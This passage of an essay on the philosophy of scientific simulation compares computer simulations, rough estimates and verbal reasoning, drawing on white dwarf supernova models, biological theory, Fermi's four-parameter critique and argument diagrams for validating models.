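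Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that their argument applies to every hypothesis about nature, so one reply is that it rules out certainty but does not make simulations worse than other theories. Another reply is that many people by validation mean only that a model is good enough for a stated purpose. Rykiel (1996) notes that some ecologists call validation essential and others call it impossible, and they probably disagree partly about the word. Oreskes and colleagues answer that somebody still has to decide what is good enough. For example, a model of a waste site may satisfy regulations that are themselves inadequate. They prefer to describe a model's fit to the data as good, fair or poor, because people are then more likely to ask by what standard.

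Systems also differ in how open they are to outside influences. Little from outside disturbs the core of the Sun, and physicists eventually measured its neutrinos directly. The groundwater beneath a waste site may change with the climate over thousands of years, and nobody can wait that long to compare the forecast with the result. The case against validation is therefore much stronger for the waste site than for the Sun.

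Oreskes and colleagues think that models are most useful for challenging accepted ideas, and that scientists should be suspicious when asked to use one to confirm a result chosen in advance. The bubble-fusion team raised the pressure in its simulation tenfold and then cited the result in support of its experiment. Bahcall's solar model, by contrast, was valuable because it disagreed with Davis's measurement and passed repeated checks, until physicists had to change the accepted theory of neutrinos.

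## Simulations compared with words and rough estimates

Kadanoff asked whether exploratory simulations improve on the older method of arguing in words, backed by order-of-magnitude estimates. The exploding white dwarf allows a direct comparison because physicists can work out part of what happens to it by hand.

### One star, by hand and by computer

In a three-dimensional simulation by the Chicago group, the rising bubble burned about 0.075 solar masses of fuel. Carbon and oxygen nuclei are heavier than the nickel they turn into by roughly 0.09 per cent, and the missing mass becomes energy:

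$$E = 0.0009 \times mc^2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{43}\ \text{joules}$$

The star's binding energy, the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity, is about 5.2 × 10⁴³ joules. The bubble supplied less than a quarter of that, and about a third of a solar mass would have to burn to blow the star apart. This estimate agrees with the simulations. Of the six three-dimensional stars that Röpke and colleagues simulated, the two that released more than the binding energy came apart and the other four did not.

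A reader can check every step of a rough estimate, including the one most likely to be wrong. Someone might estimate the binding energy as $GM^2/R$, the formula that works for a collapsing core. For 1.4 solar masses and a radius of 2,000 kilometres it gives 2.6 × 10⁴⁴ joules, five times too much. More than 1.6 solar masses would then have to burn, which is more than the star contains, so the estimate would wrongly imply that no white dwarf could explode this way. The formula leaves out the energy of the star's fast-moving electrons, which offsets most of the gravitational energy, and a physicist would spot the omission within minutes.

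Estimates also give some idea of the collision on the far side. Fuel that flows round the star without escaping moves at roughly the speed of a low orbit, $\sqrt{GM/R}$, or about 9,500 kilometres per second. The 2004 simulation gave the same speed, partly by luck, since the star had expanded by then. If the collision turns all the energy of this motion into trapped radiation, the temperature $T$ follows from

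$$aT^4 = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\rho$ the density of the squeezed fuel and $a$ a known constant. At the simulated density of 50 kilograms per cubic centimetre, the result is 1.3 billion kelvins. The simulation gave 1.4 billion.

But that density came from the simulation. It depends on how much fuel the bubble pushed aside, how far the star had expanded and how sharply the streams converged, and a short calculation can't give all of these. The density also matters most. In the tests by Röpke and colleagues, fuel at 10 tonnes per cubic centimetre could detonate at about 2 billion kelvins, while fuel at 1 tonne per cubic centimetre did not detonate even at 3 billion.

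Knowing the energy released is not enough to determine whether the collision can destroy the star, either. Four of their two-dimensional stars released nearly the same amount, between 1.07 and 1.14 × 10⁴³ joules, but only two met the conditions for a detonation. The estimate shows that the bubble cannot destroy the star by itself, but determining whether the collision can do so requires a simulation, and the simulations gave conflicting results.

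### Six counts

The earlier cases suggest how the methods compare more generally. Verbal reasoning and rough estimates need separate columns because only the estimates require numbers.

| Question | Words alone | Rough estimate | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do hidden assumptions show? | only when someone asks | those in the formula do, but omitted terms do not | the programmer has to choose, but readers may not see the choice, as with the velocities in the Berkeley water code |
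| Can it follow interacting effects? | poorly: a shrinking neutron star might help or hinder an explosion | one or two at a time | many at once, if they are in the program |
| Does it force magnitudes into the open? | no | yes | yes, but a number may come from a chosen setting, like the bubble team's factor of ten |
| How easily can a critic find the weak step? | often with one question, such as how much cooler the Sun's centre would be | by redoing the arithmetic | sometimes only after years, as with the cell size in the 2004 supernova |
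| What makes it too persuasive? | fluency and the speaker's reputation | its simplicity | realistic pictures and exact figures |
| What does a reader need to check it? | background knowledge | a pencil and a few constants | code, inputs, computing time and expertise |

Several researchers outside astrophysics have argued about these points, mostly in favour of formal models.

### Assumptions that have to be written down

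Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) argue in *The computational philosophy* that "you can't hide assumptions from a computer". They take an example from Kant, who asked what would happen if everyone broke promises whenever it was convenient, and concluded that nobody would believe promises any more. Someone who wants to simulate this has to decide what people believe about each other's reliability, who hears about a broken promise and how long they remember it, none of which Kant specified.

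Writing a simulation forces the programmer to specify every step, but readers see only what the programmer reports. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman concede that some programmers may adopt an implausible assumption because their programming language makes it easy to implement. They also admit that their evidence that modelling improves people's thinking comes from their own experience as modellers and teachers.

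Biology offers better evidence, because formal models there have overturned particular verbal theories. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) gives an example about altruism. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton proposed that animals could evolve to help others indiscriminately if they mostly met relatives, which would happen more often if the young stayed near their birthplace. Biologists long assumed that staying near home was enough for such helping to evolve. In 1992 Peter Taylor showed with a simple mathematical model that it was not. Relatives who live close together also compete with one another, and in his model the harm from this competition exactly cancels the benefit of the help.

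Another case involves stalk-eyed flies, whose females prefer males with long eyestalks. Some males carry an X chromosome that ends up in more than half of their offspring, so they father few sons. A research group proposed that long stalks signal a Y chromosome that resists this effect. A mathematical model showed that females who chose such males would do worse than females who did not choose, so the preference would not evolve. The preference could evolve if long stalks were instead associated with a normal X chromosome, provided that the genes for the two traits lay close together. Researchers then found that a rearranged stretch of chromosome links them.

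In both cases the verbal theory sounded reasonable and failed when someone worked out its consequences. However, these models are small enough for other biologists to check the mathematics. They are evidence for writing a theory down formally, which does not always require a computer, but weaker evidence for relying on a program too long for anyone to check line by line.

Servedio and colleagues also distinguish critical assumptions, which belong to the theory under test, from exploratory ones, which are worth varying, and logistical ones, which only keep the model manageable. The researchers warn that logistical assumptions must not change the result in any important way, but it can be hard to tell whether they do. The symmetry axis in the 2004 supernova simulation looked logistical because it saved computing time, but it also forced the streams to meet at a point. A program needs a value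 for every assumption, but the code doesn't show which ones the conclusion depends on.

A formal model can also give a false impression of how common something is. For example, it may show the exact conditions under which a new species can form, but researchers still have to find out how often those conditions occur in nature.

### Thought experiments and simulated ones

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman list six uses of thought experiments: to call up moral intuitions, to support claims about what would have happened, to explore how ideas are logically related, to show what is possible, to separate causes, and to follow how a system changes. They argue that simulations can sometimes do better than thought experiments at each of these except the first.

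They reason that a thought experiment works when the imagined scene is simple and resembles things people have experienced. Galileo could imagine a ball rolling on a perfectly smooth surface because everyone has watched balls roll. Intuition is a poor guide to societies, because they contain many people who react to one another, chance plays a part, and customs differ between places and periods.

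Mayo-Wilson and Zollman illustrate this with a model by Elliott Wagner. In the example, aliens want to deceive us, and both sides adjust as they learn from each exchange. If the aliens have only two signals, no meaningful language develops, as most people would guess. With three signals, the outcome in one model of learning is chaotic. The aliens fool us for a while, we catch on, and then the advantage shifts again at times nobody can predict. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman report that their own intuition had been wrong.

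In 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked what would have happened in Tajikistan's 2010 polio outbreak if health workers had vaccinated a wider range of ages. Three groups built simulations to answer this, and one found that wider vaccination would have made almost no difference. The modellers could fit their models' settings to the real outbreak and then change only the vaccination. But nobody can observe the outbreak with wider vaccination, so the answer still depends on the model being right about the effect of that change.

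Mayo-Wilson and Zollman reply to several common objections to simulations, including that programs contain errors. They see no reason to think coding errors are more common than mistakes in verbal reasoning, and they add that public code makes coding errors easier for others to find. The water dispute supports the second point, since Palmer's group found the Berkeley error within months of getting the program. The first point is a guess, because Mayo-Wilson and Zollman give no count of either kind of mistake.

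They also argue that a weak argument, properly understood, is better than none. This claim depends heavily on the argument being properly understood. The bubble-fusion simulation was a weak argument that its authors used to support an experiment.

In *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments in scientific knowledge*, Buzzoni doubts that a sharp line separates simulations from thought experiments. He thinks they differ in opacity only by degree. A very simple simulation may be easier to follow than Einstein's thought experiment about radiation in a hot cavity, and physicists have repeatedly reinterpreted famous thought experiments such as Maxwell's demon. He sees a difference in kind only between these two methods and real experiments, in which a person physically acts on the thing under study.

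He compares the two methods to a money box. Someone who watches two coins go into an empty box, and then two more, knows without looking that it holds four. But if a magician put the coins in, the only way to know is to look inside. A simulated white dwarf is like the closed box, because its results can be no more certain than what its makers knew when they wrote the simulation.

Buzzoni's comparison shows why a simulation cannot replace a measurement. But even if simulations and verbal arguments differ only in degree, a large enough difference can matter as much as a difference in kind. A determined reader can work through Einstein's argument but not through trillions of operations. Buzzoni requires that people could in principle reconstruct any computed result, but that is little help to someone who has to decide now whether to believe one. His criterion also fits astronomy awkwardly, since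 nobody acts on a supernova, although its light reaches a telescope.

He does allow one further difference, in that a simulation runs on its own once someone starts it. A person imagining a star may unconsciously steer the story towards the ending they expect, while the Chicago team's program produced a collision nobody was looking for.

### Why some scientists prefer equations

According to Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) in *Computing the Perfect Model*, economists use computers heavily but seldom simulate. They distinguish simulation, which imitates a process, from computation that works out what a mathematical model implies. Economists mostly accept computers for this kind of computation, when they cannot solve their equations on paper.

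Their preference has a practical basis. The balance between a galaxy's inflow and outflow fits in one short formula, and a reader can see from it what happens if outflows double. With a simulation, researchers have to run the program again to find out. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon discussed the objection that people can inspect an analytic model directly but not a simulation. He defended simulations on the ground that researchers can vary them and see which results stay the same. This is a reasonable answer when a run takes little computing time, but it is less useful for a simulated star that takes millions of processor hours. Varying a simulation also cannot reveal an error that every version shares.

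Smeenk and Gallagher also explain why it is hard for a critic to remove one part of a large program, such as its cooling rule, and test it separately. Modellers tune the program for its overall behaviour, and afterwards a part may no longer do what its designers intended. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity". A tuned program may match observations because errors cancel at particular settings, and then fail elsewhere.

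For example, simulations of dark matter produce far more small clumps than the number of small galaxies astronomers see. The cause could be the limited resolution, the way the program softens gravity at short distances, the nature of dark matter, or the behaviour of gas and stars. Smeenk and Gallagher report that researchers have found it difficult to tell which. In a verbal account of the same mismatch, only the last two could be the cause, because only a program can have the first two faults.

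### Fermi and the four parameters

Simulations can also persuade people more than they should. *Steps towards "Quantum Gravity" and the practice of science* (2009) remarks on the beauty and "convincing power" of computer animations, and recommends being suspicious of results that fit expectations too nicely. Numbers can also be too persuasive, as the physicist Freeman Dyson learned in 1953.

As a young professor at Cornell, Dyson had spent several years with his students calculating how particles called mesons scatter off protons, using a theory of the strong force that holds nuclei together. Their graphs agreed quite well with measurements by Enrico Fermi in Chicago, so Dyson took a bus there to show them to him. As Dyson (2004) recalled, Fermi hardly glanced at the graphs. He said that a good calculation needs either a clear physical picture or a precise and consistent mathematical method,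 and that Dyson had neither.

Dyson asked Fermi whether the agreement with the measurements impressed him. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculation contained. There were four, which came from the procedures the group had used to stop its sums from growing without limit. Fermi then quoted his friend John von Neumann, who used to say that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make its trunk wiggle with a fifth. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, Dyson said the whole discussion lasted 10 or 15 minutes. The group finished and published the work so that the students would have a paper, then moved on to other subjects.

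The arithmetic behind the joke is simple. The curve

$$y = p + qx + rx^2 + sx^3$$

has four adjustable numbers and passes exactly through any four points with different values of $x$. A perfect fit to four measurements is therefore no evidence for the curve. A good fit to forty would be some evidence, because most sets of forty measurements would not lie near any such curve. So the number of parameters matters only in relation to the data, and a modeller should report both.

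Fermi turned out to be right. Mesons and protons consist of quarks, which nobody had yet proposed, so no theory of the time could have been adequate. In a few sentences, Fermi had pointed out a weakness that years of calculation had not revealed. Dyson stressed that Fermi's intuition had saved him, since his results did not disagree with the data.

This is only one story, and Dyson is the source of both versions. People remember when a great physicist's quick judgement was right. Many particle physicists just as quickly blamed the solar neutrino puzzle on a slightly cooler Sun, and they were wrong. Fermi's two demands are more useful than his intuition because anyone can apply them. The 2004 supernova simulation had a clear physical picture, in which gravity holds fuel close to the star until it collides, but its numerical results did not converge as the grid became finer.

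### Explaining a run with a simple model

Researchers can combine the methods by using a simulation to find out what happens and then looking for a short explanation that others can check. Röpke and colleagues did this for the main trend in their two-dimensional runs, which was that the collision was stronger in stars with less burning.

Their explanation is that burning makes the star expand, which thins the colliding matter. Thinner matter also needs more energy per kilogram to reach a given temperature, because more of the heat goes into radiation.

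One could also argue the opposite in words, since more burning produces more ash, which pushes harder on the fuel. The runs showed that the expansion has the larger effect, although the gain levelled off in stars lit very far from the centre. The runs therefore made it possible to choose between two plausible explanations, and readers can follow the chosen one without reading any code.

People can also apply a short explanation to cases that nobody has computed. Röpke and colleagues got their hottest collisions by igniting the simulated star unrealistically far from its center. They suggested that a bubble ignited closer to the center might have the same effect if the flame burned less fuel on its way out. The Chicago group's later simulations, which used a slower flame, fitted this, although a jet helped compress the fuel.

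The same reasoning was less reliable when they used it to judge a single star, because a trend across many runs is a better guide to what matters than to what one star will do. The Chicago run that burned 0.075 solar masses had stopped before any collision. Röpke and colleagues expected that it would have failed to detonate, because its energy fell within the range of their own three-dimensional runs that failed. But some of their two-dimensional stars with about that much energy had detonated, and others had not.

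### Drawing the argument

Modellers can also combine the methods by stating in words what each part of a simulation is for. Scheiner, in *The Role of Theory in Biology*, recommends that they justify in detail both their mathematical choices, such as treating time as continuous, and their biological ones, such as giving males a higher death rate.

Engineers who certify aircraft draw a tree with a claim at the top, such as that a system is acceptably safe, and divide it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. In *Using argument notation to engineer biological simulations with increased confidence*, Alden, Andrews and colleagues (2015) adapted this method to their simulation of how immune tissue forms in the gut of unborn mice. Their top claim is that the simulation is fit for its purpose. The diagram records the evidence and assumptions behind each part and marks a claim as "undeveloped"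 if nobody has supported it yet, which they regard as an honest record of a gap in knowledge.

In an earlier poster, *Arguing the Validity of Models and Simulations for Scientific Exploration*, Polack, Andrews and colleagues sketched a diagram for a program meant to replace an older simulation of plants. To show that the two were equivalent enough, the team would argue that both programs represent the same science, use comparable approximations and give the same results, both in the original experiments and at the limits of the old model's range. The scientist responsible for the old program had to accept the argument.

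In this form, the central claim of the 2004 supernova paper might read as follows for a white dwarf of 1.36 solar masses ignited slightly off centre.

- Main claim: the colliding surface streams start a detonation.
  - Claim A: the star is still in one piece when the streams meet.
    - Evidence: the bubble burns about 5 per cent of the star, which by the hand estimate supplies about a fifth of the binding energy.
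    - Assumption: the flame rule does not burn too little fuel.
  - Claim B: the collision brings fuel to 1.7 tonnes per cubic centimetre and 2.2 billion kelvins.
    - Evidence: one simulation.
    - Assumptions: the star is symmetric around an axis, and 8-kilometre cells are small enough.
  - Claim C: fuel in this condition detonates.
    - Undeveloped: the paper asserts it without a calculation or a reference.
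  - Claim D: the same happens without the axis and with smaller cells.
    - Undeveloped: the paper reports no such runs.

A reader of this diagram could have seen in 2004, without running a simulation, that claims C and D needed work. Later studies challenged these two claims. Röpke and colleagues' tests with balls of hot fuel count against C, and their three-dimensional simulations of stars count against D. The hand estimate strongly supports claim A, so the simulation is needed for the claims that no estimate can address.

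*Dialectic Models for Documenting and Conducting Simulation Studies* (Zschaler, Wilsdorf and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to arguments that change over time. It describes 16 moves that a proponent or an opponent can make, such as proposing a model, supporting it, or presenting an experiment that contradicts it. Moves only add to the diagram, so abandoned models and failed experiments stay on record. Software then works out which claims still stand. In the supernova case, the hot-ball tests would defeat claim C. The Chicago group's later runs, in which a jet compressed the fuel further, would be new support for the main claim. The finding that coarse cells can produce a false detonation would be an attack on that support.

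However, the software would treat a decisive refutation and a worrying trend in a few runs as equally strong attacks unless someone judged which deserved an answer. Zschaler and colleagues present their program as a test of feasibility and tried it on a published study of signals between cells.

A diagram also contains only what its makers thought to include. The Berkeley group would probably have listed its choice of velocities as a standard method, and the entry would have looked sound. Alden and colleagues worry that a detailed rationale might make other researchers less willing to challenge a result. A tidy diagram can be as persuasive as a film of an exploding star, so critics still need access to the simulation's program.
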